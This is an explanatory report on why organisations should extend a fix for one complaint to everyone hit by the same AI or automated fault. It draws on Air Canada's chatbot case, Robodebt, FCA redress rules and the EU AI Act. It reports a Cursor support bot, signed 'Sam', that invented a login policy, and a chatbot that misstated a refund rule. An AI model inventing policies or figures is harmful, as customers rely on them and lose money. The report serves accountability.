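# Extending the fix for one user's complaint to everyone affected by the same AI failure

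## What does it mean to fix a failure for everyone, and not only for the person who complained?

Fixing an AI failure for everyone means looking for its cause and for the other people it affected, most of whom have not complained. An organisation that uses AI to answer customers' questions, drive cars, or decide on loans, benefits and insurance claims often learns of a mistake because one person writes in about it. It usually responds by correcting that person's case, by refunding the money, reversing the decision or apologising. But if a wrong document or a badly worded instruction caused the mistake, it has probably caused others, and it will keep causing them until somebody removes it.

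The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it to serve people or make decisions about them. One company can be both. A *report* is one person's account of one bad output or decision, and a *complaint* is a report that also asks the organisation to put something right. The *fault* is the cause of the bad output or decision, such as a programming bug, a line in the prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives the model), a wrong figure in a source document, or a tendency the model picked up in training. The *failure class* is every output, past and future, that the same fault produces, whether or not anyone reported it.

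### An airline that gives the wrong deadline

This report uses one invented example throughout. An airline's support assistant, a chatbot running on an outside provider's model, tells a customer that she can claim a refund within 90 days, when the real limit is 30. She relies on the answer, claims too late, and complains. Over the six weeks in question, the assistant had 200,000 conversations about refunds.

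How many of those belong to the failure class depends on the cause of the error, which the complaint does not reveal. One help page about one type of fare may have the wrong number in it, in which case the class includes only the answers that drew on that page. Or the model might tend to supply a plausible number whenever it cannot find the true one. The class would then include answers about baggage and rebooking as well, and the airline would have to look beyond refund conversations. The customer's screenshot would be identical either way, so the airline cannot determine who counts as affected until it finds the cause.

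The example is modelled on two real cases. One is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which allowed no applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week of booking the first, and then exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also argued that it had offered a $200 coupon,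 which Moffatt had not accepted, and that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay $812.02, including fees and interest. The trade press still treats the case as the reference point on chatbot misstatements (for example, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, 2026). But the decision concerned only one passenger, so the tribunal did not need to ask how many other bereaved travellers had read the same answer.

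The other model is Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the company Anysphere. In April 2025 some users found that the software logged them out when they switched between devices, and wrote to customer support. A reply signed "Sam" described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy. As Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported, Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. Word spread on Reddit and Hacker News, users reportedly cancelled subscriptions, and the co-founder Michael Truell apologised in public. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which carries The Register's account, adds what happened next: Anysphere refunded the developer who had raised the matter and began labelling AI-written support emails. It also appears to have traced the logouts to a timing bug on slow connections. (eWeek links them to a security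 update.)

Cursor had two faults at once, and they affected different groups of people. The session bug affected users on slow connections, whether or not they wrote to support, while the invented policy affected only users who wrote in. Some of the users who cancelled may have experienced neither fault and only read the thread.

### Who counts as affected

Three groups are easy to confuse: the people who gave the system the same input as the complainant, the people affected by the same fault, and the people who were harmed. Made-up numbers for the airline show how much these groups can differ.

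Suppose 900 customers asked, in various wordings, how long they had to claim a refund. A language model's answers can vary between conversations, and the assistant gave 650 of them the right figure, 30 days, but told the other 250 they had 90. Another 150 customers asked about something else, such as a cancelled connection, and the assistant mentioned the incorrect 90-day limit in passing. The fault therefore reached 400 people, or one refund conversation in 500 if each person had one conversation. Most of them claimed promptly anyway or never wanted a refund, but 60 missed the 30-day deadline and lost money.

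| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Asked the complainant's question | 900 |
| Received the wrong limit | 400 |
| Lost a refund because of it | 60 |

If the airline wrote to everyone who asked the complainant's question, it would trouble 650 people who need nothing and miss 150 who were misinformed. If it searched its refused claims instead, it might find many of the sixty, but not those who realised they were late and never applied. It would also miss customers who have not yet lost their refund. Somebody who read the wrong limit last week may still be within the real one, and a message today would save that refund. The number of people harmed therefore depends partly on how quickly the airline acts. People outside the 400 can also be harmed, if a passenger passes the wrong date on to a companion who never used the chatbot.

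### Why so few people complain

A person has to notice a failure before complaining about it. A wrong answer like "90 days" looks the same as a right one, so the customer who reads it discovers the mistake only when trying to claim in the second or third month.

Even people who know that a decision has gone against them rarely contest it. For example, KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that US health insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%. This is probably partly because some patients don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51% of consumers were unsure whether they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 9% believed they could not.

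Many of those denials, however, were correct. A quarter of the reasons that insurers recorded were administrative, such as duplicate claims and missing information, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed. People with a good case presumably appeal more often than people with none, so the complaint rate among wronged people would be higher than one in 320.

The picture is quite different for prior authorisation, where the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reviewed again. The appeal rate ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan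 to 19.9% at CVS Health. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. It gives no appeal rate, because insurers are not required to publish how many appeals they received. With reversal rates this high, many of the unappealed denials were probably wrong too. It is hard to estimate how many, because people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, and some reversals only mean that missing paperwork turned up.

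British surveys give much higher rates. The *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, asked people who had had a problem with a financial product whether they had complained. Between 13% (mortgages) and 37% (pensions they had recently drawn on, a small sample) had done so. The most common reason for not complaining was that nothing would happen, given by 40% to 60% of those who hadn't complained, depending on the product. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), which covered purchases of every kind, found a higher rate. Consumers acted on 78% of problems and contacted the seller in 75% of those cases, so sellers heard about nearly six problems in ten.

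That is evidence against the idea that almost nobody complains. But Addario and colleagues defined a problem as something that had caused the consumer stress, cost them money or taken up their time, so the survey could only count problems that people had noticed. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute (CTSI) said in its response that many consumers may not know they have suffered a loss. The people who speak up are also not a representative sample of everyone affected. Addario and colleagues found that younger consumers and those in financial difficulty were more likely to have problems and less likely to do anything about them.

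The closest evidence for AI assistants concerns feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers using a coding assistant inside Google, about 36,000 turns of conversation. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, while automated analysis of what they typed found negative sentiment in about 7%. Even if every click had been a thumbs-down, there would have been roughly one for every twelve turns that showed displeasure. The automated analysis matched human judges on only 85% of the negative turns they checked. Clicking a button is also much less trouble than making a complaint. Nam and colleagues also note that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong, as the airline customer was.

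Much of the gap between 0.3% and nearly 60% comes from different denominators. The surveys cover only people who already know they have a problem. A deployer needs the complaint rate among everyone the fault affected, which is the share who notice multiplied by the share of those who then complain. Suppose that within the six weeks, 2% of the misinformed airline customers try to claim late and discover the mistake, and a quarter of those complain, which is about the share the FCA found for everyday bank accounts. The rate is then 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or one in 200.

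### What one complaint says about the number affected

If each of the *N* affected people complains independently with probability 1/200, the airline should expect *N*/200 complaints. It has received one, so the natural estimate is *N* = 200.

Because one complaint is so little data, the 95% interval around that estimate is very wide. It contains the values of *N* for which getting exactly one complaint would not be very unusual. If only 5 people were affected, the chance of getting any complaint would be about 2.5%. If about 1,100 were affected, the airline would expect five or six complaints, and the chance of one or none would again be about 2.5%. The interval therefore runs from about 5 to about 1,100. The lower end is less certain than these figures suggest, since the airline is doing this calculation only because a complaint came in, and the complainant could still be the only customer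 affected. Having no complaints would not have been reassuring either, because a fault that reached 600 people would produce none about one time in twenty.

All this assumed that the complaint rate was known. It is a guess, and the answer moves in proportion to it:

| Complaint rate | Where such a rate occurs | Estimate from one complaint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | HealthCare.gov claims (KFF) | 320 | 8 to 1,800 |
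| 0.5% | Assumed for the airline | 200 | 5 to 1,100 |
| 1.6% | Medicare Advantage, lowest insurer (KFF) | 63 | 2 to 350 |
| 11.5% | Medicare Advantage, all insurers (KFF) | 9 | 1 to 46 |
| 24% | Everyday bank accounts (FCA) | 4 | 1 to 20 |

None of these rates comes from people whom a chatbot had misled. The assumption that people complain independently is also doubtful. Cursor's users read one another's posts, so after months of silence a single thread can prompt a hundred complaints in an afternoon, even if the number of people affected hasn't changed. The calculation does show that a single complaint can't be taken to mean a single victim, but someone has to look at the conversations to find out whether the airline should expect four people or four hundred.

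The airline then has four tasks. First, it has to find the fault. Second, it has to find the other people affected by doing a *lookback*, which is a search of past conversations for other members of the failure class. Third, it has to tell those people and give them *redress*, which is a remedy such as a refund or a corrected decision. Fourth, it has to repair the fault and check that the repair also works on cases nobody reported. How much of this the law requires for people who never complained depends on the country and the industry.

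## What happens when each complaint is settled on its own?

An organisation that settles each complaint separately can lose the same argument hundreds of times without changing how it treats everyone else. This happened in Robodebt, the scheme the Australian government used from 2015 to 2020 to calculate and collect supposed welfare debts. It is the best-documented case of its kind because a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) later questioned the officials who ran it.

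Robodebt was rule-based automation, with no machine learning. The commission described it as "a system of business rules" and called it extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The fault was an arithmetic step that officials had chosen themselves, so nobody needed to work out what a model had learned.

### How averaging produced false debts

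Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), by Emilios Kyrou, the judge who heads the tribunal that reviews welfare debts, explains how the Robodebt scheme estimated those earnings. The scheme took the income an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period the report covered. If the average was higher than the income the recipient had declared, the recipient had to explain the difference. Anyone who did not reply, or whose explanation the department rejected, got a debt.

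Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. While on the benefit she truthfully declares no income. Her annual income is $13,000, so averaging gives her $13,000 / 26 = $500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $150 (a simplified rule), she appears to have received 0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $175 too much each fortnight, or $2,275 in all. The scheme also added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings her bill to $2,502.50, although she owes nothing. A person who earned $500 every fortnight would have the same annual total, so the two cases can't be told apart from the tax figure alone.

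Before Robodebt, the government also compared tax and welfare records, but a compliance officer looked into the worst mismatches and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt dropped that check and left recipients to disprove the figure. The Law Society Journal reports that by late 2016 the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week. It recovered the money from people's benefits and tax refunds, or through debt collectors. Its lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

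### Hundreds of rulings, one at a time

A person who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. Its first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish the results. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, asked the department to answer several questions of law and invited it to the hearing. (Human Services and Social Services shared the scheme, and Kyrou treats them as one department.) The department did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaging was unlawful and set the debt aside.

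The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. It kept using averaging on everyone else and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. According to Kyrou, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-tier decisions from 2016 to 2022 and accepted averaging in about 114. The department appealed none of the adverse decisions to the second tier, where the tribunal usually publishes its reasons. It justified continuing because not every tribunal member had rejected the method. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

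The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. According to APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt raised wholly or partly by averaging. BTW Media reports a settlement fund of $112 million, on top of the refunds. By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which probably includes people who received a demand but never paid. Even using the lower figure, the tribunal ruled on averaging about once for every 700 people who paid.

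If the department could pick out all the averaged debts in 2020, it could probably have done so in 2017. Carney told ABC News (2023) that acting on his rulings might have limited the harm to a few hundred people. That estimate looks too low, given how many notices had gone out before his first ruling, but acting on the rulings would have spared people three more years of new debts.

### Did nobody notice, or did nobody want to know?

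The royal commission found that there was "no system or policy in place" for the two departments to review tribunal decisions systematically, raise important ones with senior officers or tell each other about them. The head of the department had a legal duty to pay due regard to relevant rulings, but never learned of the adverse ones. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, told the commission that she had not read the 2017 ruling. She said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and a branch of 400 people could not read them all. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Although the branch had other work, it needed only a few people to sort the decisions and notice that the same objection kept coming up.

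In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court observed that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or had appealed so that a court could settle the question.

Overload can't be the whole explanation, though. The lawyers who warned about averaging in 2014 and the official who advised against a challenge in 2018 both understood the problem. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) lists among the commission's findings "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. The Australian Government's response quotes the commission's finding that ministers chose in 2017 to "double down" and attack people who complained. Even with a better system for reading rulings, some people in the organisation already had reasons to ignore them. The Royal Commission into the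 Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that departmental staff identify significant rulings and bring them to the department head, and that the tribunal publish such rulings so that a department could no longer keep them to itself.

### Why organisations contain complaints

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) gives a better picture of how organisations ordinarily handle complaints one at a time, since most of them are not hiding an unlawful scheme. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined four of them: Services Australia (the successor to Human Services), the Department of Home Affairs, the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) and Comcare, which runs workers' compensation for federal employees. These four accounted for 96% of cases lodged with the tribunal between July 2023 and May 2024. Investigators read the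 agencies' procedures and held 14 interviews, mainly with operational staff, but did not speak to anyone who had appealed. The evidence is therefore better on what the agencies intended than on how people fared.

All four agencies were willing to share lessons from tribunal cases, but most had no agency-wide way of doing so. Services Australia had improved since Robodebt, and one of its branches now checks each tribunal decision for wider implications. Home Affairs left this to its business areas, some of which studied rulings closely while others had little contact with them.

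One reason complaints are settled individually is that separate teams handle the complaint and its cause. The person handling a complaint can usually fix that case but has no authority over the rule, document or software that caused it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman said that agencies sometimes seem to leave tribunal cases to relatively junior in-house lawyers, and found that lessons often weren't passed on beyond the legal department. An airline could easily have the same problem if its customer relations staff approve refunds while an outside supplier maintains the chatbot.

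Settling one complaint is also cheaper, at least at first. In the invented airline example, paying the complainant takes one refund, while paying everyone who lost money takes sixty, plus the cost of finding them. Similarly, agencies that lost a case they considered insignificant generally complied even if they believed the tribunal was wrong, because an appeal would cost more than it was worth. This is sensible for a single dispute about facts, but not when the same dispute keeps returning and staff call it insignificant each time.

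Liability is another reason to settle complaints one at a time. Writing to other affected people tells them that they may have a claim and gives them a document to support it. The 2018 advice on Robodebt is an unusually frank example of the fear of publicity, but a company that has quietly offered one customer a coupon has much the same incentive to avoid attention. Some regulators, particularly in finance, change that incentive by requiring firms to look beyond the individual complaint.

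Settlement also ends a case without a ruling that anyone else can rely on, and the person who appealed has what they wanted and no reason to continue. About three-quarters of Comcare's tribunal cases and of the NDIA's planning cases settle, as do up to 81% of Centrelink cases that reach a second review (Centrelink is the part of Services Australia that pays benefits). None of the four agencies made a point of analysing settled cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish why so many Centrelink cases settled, partly because agencies did not generally record the reasons in detail. Settlements at the NDIA had led some people to believe that they could get funding for certain supports, such as specialist housing, only by appealing. If they were right, the agency was giving different answers to people with the same needs, depending on whether they appealed.

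Performance targets can make this worse. Comcare had the most developed strategy of the four, and it credited that strategy with cutting open tribunal cases from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in mid-2023. But its targets measured how quickly cases ended and how often it succeeded in them. Better first decisions would reduce the number of open cases, and so would faster settlements that left the cause unfixed, so the lower total doesn't show how much each contributed.

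The Ombudsman made three recommendations, and the NDIA accepted them all. Agencies should publish a commitment to learn from tribunal cases, with concrete steps. They should train staff to use the tribunal's new procedures for escalating important cases. They should also report to senior executives every quarter on patterns in the outcomes, including settlements, and set measurable goals for improvement.

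### When the organisation thinks the ruling is wrong

Confining a ruling to its own case can be reasonable. A first-tier tribunal decision settles one person's dispute and does not bind later tribunal members as a court's judgment would. Members sometimes disagree, as they did over averaging. Many cases also depend on their own facts, and the NDIA told the Ombudsman that one person's disability plan often reveals little about another's. If an agency changes thousands of decisions because of a ruling that a court later overturns, it has to change them all back.

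The usual argument is that an agency that disagrees with a ruling should ask a court for a binding answer. Legal costs need not prevent this, because the government can cover them. Since the mid-1990s, the Australian Taxation Office has run a programme that pays taxpayers' reasonable legal costs in cases that could clarify the law for others. In Robodebt, the department neither accepted the rulings nor appealed them, even though it used the same disputed method in every case.

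A later Australian dispute is a much closer comparison. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) concerned Matthew Chaplin, who received youth allowance in 2014 and 2015 while working casually at a grocery store. He should have declared his pay before tax but declared it after tax. The law counted income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Chaplin's payslips did not show which days he had worked, and his pay weeks did not line up with his benefit fortnights.

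Until 2020 Centrelink dealt with such mismatches by *income apportionment*, dividing a payslip's total between the benefit fortnights it overlapped. This differed from Robodebt's averaging but was also unlawful. To recalculate the old debts, the department wanted to count income in the fortnight the person received it if nobody could establish when they had earned it. Chaplin argued that such income could not count at all.

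The department asked the tribunal for a second review, which everyone agreed to treat as a test case. In August 2024 a panel of three, including Kyrou, rejected both readings in the decision known as *FTXB*, after Chaplin's pseudonym. The panel decided that the relevant date for wages was when he became legally entitled to them, and that the law did not permit the department's reading. Chaplin still owed $806.16, the sum the department had calculated. He appealed, and the department asked the court to uphold the result on the department's reading.

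Up to this point the department had done what it failed to do during Robodebt. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced how it would treat everyone else. It paused most reviews and new debts until the court ruled. If someone asked for an earlier decision and had compelling reasons, officials would apply the department's interpretation rather than the tribunal's. They would also tell the person about the appeal and warn that the debt might change. In December, Kyrou (2024) formally asked in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* whether an agency should follow the tribunal's interpretation in later cases until it is overturned.

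The Full Court of the Federal Court then accepted the department's reading in July 2025, with one of the three judges dissenting, according to Chaplin's submissions to the High Court of Australia (2026). The High Court unanimously dismissed his appeal on 17 June 2026. The worry that a ruling may be wrong is therefore reasonable, since the department might have had to redo many old debts if it had recalculated them all on the tribunal's reading in 2024.

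The department was not necessarily free to disregard the ruling while it waited. Six days after the High Court's judgment, the *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) answered Kyrou's question. It was issued by the Administrative Review Council, which oversees the federal review system. An agency that disagrees with a decision may appeal, ask for a stay (an order suspending the decision) or pause the other affected cases. If it does none of these, the council expects it to apply the law as the tribunal or court has stated it. By that standard, the department's pause was proper, but its exception for people who asked for a decision was probably not. The exception did far less damage than Robodebt, because the department announced it and a court was already considering the question.

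Countries differ on when an agency may refuse to apply a ruling to other cases. Canada's border agency discontinued its appeal against a tribunal ruling on customs declarations, then refused to apply the ruling to three other importers in the same position. The tribunal called this an abuse of process, and the Federal Court of Appeal held that agencies must generally follow the tribunals that regulate them, Law Times reports. The Legal Action Group's *Suspending the effect of a decision* explains that a British agency can't have the Upper Tribunal suspend a decision merely to avoid applying it to other cases during an appeal. American agencies sometimes refuse to follow court rulings, a practice known as "nonacquiescence". The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Nonacquiescence* notes that this attracts the most criticism when an agency defies the court that will review its decision.

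Australia's new safeguards worked in the Chaplin dispute, but slowly. Kyrou had predicted that the reformed tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024, would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 had it existed then. He raised the *FTXB* problem within four months of the ruling, but the Administrative Review Council declined to hold a full inquiry. It took 18 months to publish its position, missing the February 2026 deadline in its *ARC Statement of Position*. By then the courts had settled the legal question.

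Parliament also passed an Act in December 2025 that retrospectively validated past decisions whose only defect was income apportionment (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Lye (2026), the department's current head, announced a separate scheme that offers up to $600 for each affected debt. That is generous compared with the median affected debt of $330 reported in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*. But people have to apply, and the average debt is 19 years old.

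A second notice, in 2025, is a better example of someone finding a wider problem through individual cases. Kyrou (2026) reports that a member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed similar cases arriving repeatedly from families in financial hardship. An automated process was taking their tax refunds to repay alleged benefit debts without checking whether they had already agreed a repayment plan. The staff member reported the pattern, and the council opened an inquiry in November 2025 that was still running in July 2026.

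A company whose chatbot gives a wrong deadline can seldom use the department's defence. When the airline refunds the customer it told "90 days", it accepts that the answer was wrong, and it has no disputed ruling to appeal. It therefore can't cite legal uncertainty as a reason to leave out the other 399 people who received the same answer.

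## Who has a duty to act for people who never complained?

In most countries, an airline that told 400 customers the wrong refund deadline could settle with the one who complained and wait to hear from the rest, because general consumer law mostly relies on somebody making a claim or a regulator opening a case. If a British insurer's chatbot made the same mistake, the insurer would have to put things right even for customers who hadn't complained, once it knew that customers had lost money.

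### The rules for British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) marks each provision in its handbook with R for a binding rule or G for guidance, which explains how to comply but does not bind a firm by itself. In the FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules*, the passage on root causes is a rule, while the passage on customers who have not complained is guidance.

Rule 1.3.3R requires a firm to take reasonable steps to find and remedy "any recurring or systemic problems" as it handles complaints. For example, the firm can analyse individual complaints for common causes, consider whether those causes affect other products or processes, and correct them where reasonable. An insurer whose chatbot misquoted a cancellation deadline would therefore have to find out where the figure came from. It should also check whether the same source feeds its renewal emails, even if nobody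 has complained about those. The rule does not mention compensation.

Guidance 1.3.3BG suggests that firms organise this work by collecting information on the causes of complaints, deciding which causes to tackle first, reporting regularly to senior staff and recording what those staff decide. The information should include complaints that firms resolve within three business days, as these are easy to overlook.

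Under Guidance 1.3.6G, a firm that finds a recurring or systemic problem should consider whether it ought to act for customers who may have lost out "but who have not complained". It should work out how many people the problem may have harmed and how badly, then consider whether it would be fair and reasonable to offer redress proactively, which may mean contacting them. On its own, this guidance is fairly weak, since a firm could consider the question and decide to do nothing.

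Since July 2023, however, a binding rule in the Consumer Duty, a set of standards for how firms treat retail customers, has covered much of the same ground. Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations*, if a firm learns from complaints, its own monitoring "or from any other source" that it has caused retail customers foreseeable harm, it must take appropriate action to rectify the situation, including redress where appropriate.

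The FCA's *PRIN 2A.10 Redress or other appropriate action* sets out what a firm must do for a harmed customer who has not complained. The firm must investigate competently and impartially, assess what remedy is appropriate, and offer it. It must also promptly explain to the customer what harm it found and what it has decided, and say that the customer can complain about the decision. If it has no way to contact the customer directly, it must take all reasonable steps to get the message to them, for instance by asking whoever sold the product to pass it on.

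The rule excludes risks inherent in a product, if the firm reasonably believed that customers understood and accepted them. The usual example is an investment that falls in value. A false answer from a chatbot is hard to describe as a risk of this kind. A firm would also struggle to call the harm unforeseeable, because language models are well known for inventing figures.

A bigger limitation is that the duty begins only when the firm identifies harm, and a firm that never searches its chatbot's conversations might not identify any. Rule 1.3.3R helps, but it starts from complaints, so it does little about a fault nobody has complained about. The Consumer Duty's separate monitoring rules should narrow this gap.

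### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 the FCA published *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (FG26/2). The guidance doesn't change the rules but adds examples, mostly from the FCA's own supervision of firms. Where an example of poor practice relates to a rule, the FCA considers the practice unlikely to comply with that rule.

One of those examples closely resembles the situation in this report. A firm kept losing the same kind of dispute at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints that firms and customers cannot settle. It then offered redress to customers with open complaints but chose not to look for others, although the sums were significant. The FCA concluded that "the issue was not truly addressed".

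The guidance also says a firm should estimate the harm by asking what the root cause was, how long the problem has lasted, how many other customers it may have affected, whether vulnerable customers fared differently and what redress would cost in total. The firm then has to decide which dates, products and customers to include, and several examples show how that can go wrong. One insurer first counted only the customers affected after it had noticed a pricing error, then went back to the day the error began. Another firm left out former customers without trying to contact them. A third refused to pay anyone owed less than £250 without looking into who those people were. If the sixty airline customers had each lost £100, a £250 cut-off would exclude all of them.

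A firm does not have to run a redress exercise for every fault. In one example of good practice, a system error mispriced an insurance product for a single day, with almost no effect on what customers paid. The insurer fixed the error and decided against a redress exercise, but it wrote to the affected customers and invited them to complain. In another example, a system change briefly locked customers out of their accounts but caused no tangible harm, and the firm took no further action.

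The FCA also lets firms choose between *opt-in* and *opt-out* schemes. An opt-in scheme leaves out anyone who does not reply, while an opt-out scheme includes everyone eligible who does not decline. The FCA expects an opt-out scheme to reach more people because some customers will miss the firm's letter, put it aside or be too unwell to deal with it. Its example of poor practice is a firm that planned an opt-in scheme with a single letter.

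Some firms and other respondents asked the regulator, the FCA, to set a minimum sum below which firms would not have to repay customers. The FCA declined in *CP26/9* (2026), a paper that combines final policy with further proposals, because a small loss can matter to a customer even when repaying it costs the firm more than the loss itself, and a general threshold would treat people who suffered the same harm differently. It suggested that firms reduce the cost of repayment by using automation, simplifying their schemes and finding problems earlier. It would accept thresholds only in exceptional cases, such as when a firm acts quickly on minimal losses.

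The same paper finalised guidance, in force since 1 June 2026, on when a firm should report a redress problem to the regulator. The original proposal listed problems that:

- affect more than 40% of a product's customers;
- could cost more than £10 million, or half the product's annual revenue;
- cost consumers more than £10,000 each on average;
- cause a spike in complaints, or threaten the firm's solvency.

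The FCA went ahead with some amendments and told firms to use their judgement about problems below the thresholds. A chatbot error that affected one conversation in 500 would probably fall below all the numerical thresholds. The firm would still owe its customers redress, but the regulator might never hear about the fault.

Firms also dispute how far one ruling should count in other cases. FCA guidance encourages them to learn from the Ombudsman's decisions, and they object that individual decisions can therefore become general standards without consultation. Australia's social services department had much the same worry about the tribunal's ruling in the Chaplin dispute. The FCA has put off its answer until it is clearer how the rest of the government's reforms will work.

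It is less clear how well firms follow all this. For *Complaints and root cause analysis*, the FCA asked firms in January 2024 how they identified harm and what they had changed as a result. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the poor practice the FCA found included analysis too general to reveal systemic problems, failure to act on harm already identified, and failure to check that a change had worked. Another law firm, TLT (2026), reads the latest version as suggesting that firms relying only on formally logged complaints probably miss some of the harm. The review focused on procedures and examples, so it doesn't measure what share of customers who never complained receive any money.

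### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which are those used as safety components of regulated products (covered by the Act's Annex I) or for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits (Annex III). An airline's refund chatbot fits neither category. The Act requires that customers can tell they are talking to a machine, but it has no specific rule about a chatbot giving the wrong refund deadline.

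Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*). The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

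Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and, if it appears dangerous, to warn the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for the most serious ones. A serious incident can be a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a deployer cannot reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the deployer must report the incident itself.

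None of these articles requires anyone to tell the affected people that the system failed. Suppose a faulty credit-scoring model wrongly rejects 5,000 loan applicants. The provider would have to repair the model and inform the banks using it, and possibly the authorities, but the Act would not require the banks to write to the 5,000 applicants. Applicants have a right to know that a high-risk system is being used in decisions about them, and they can ask for an explanation of a decision, but this helps only those who already suspect something is wrong. Market surveillance authorities can order warnings to users at risk, and the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies recalling a dangerous product to contact the consumers they can identify, but a wrongly refused loan is not usually that kind of danger.

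### Which of these duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 20 and 26. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The first harmonised standard for AI providers came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

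It is less clear whether the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 apply yet. The amendment does not postpone them, and under *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* anything not otherwise listed has applied since 2 August 2026, so read literally they are already in force. But they cover only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, has been postponed. The European Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The most sensible reading is probably that the two articles have nothing to apply to until December 2027, although the amendment does not say so.

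Many existing systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives providers an incentive to make narrow repairs. If a credit-scoring model from 2026 is found to have a fault in 2028, blocking the reported error would probably leave the model outside the rules, whereas rebuilding it to remove the cause might bring it under all of them. The European Union presumably did not intend this incentive, and its strength will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

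Two relevant duties apply today. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has also banned certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards.

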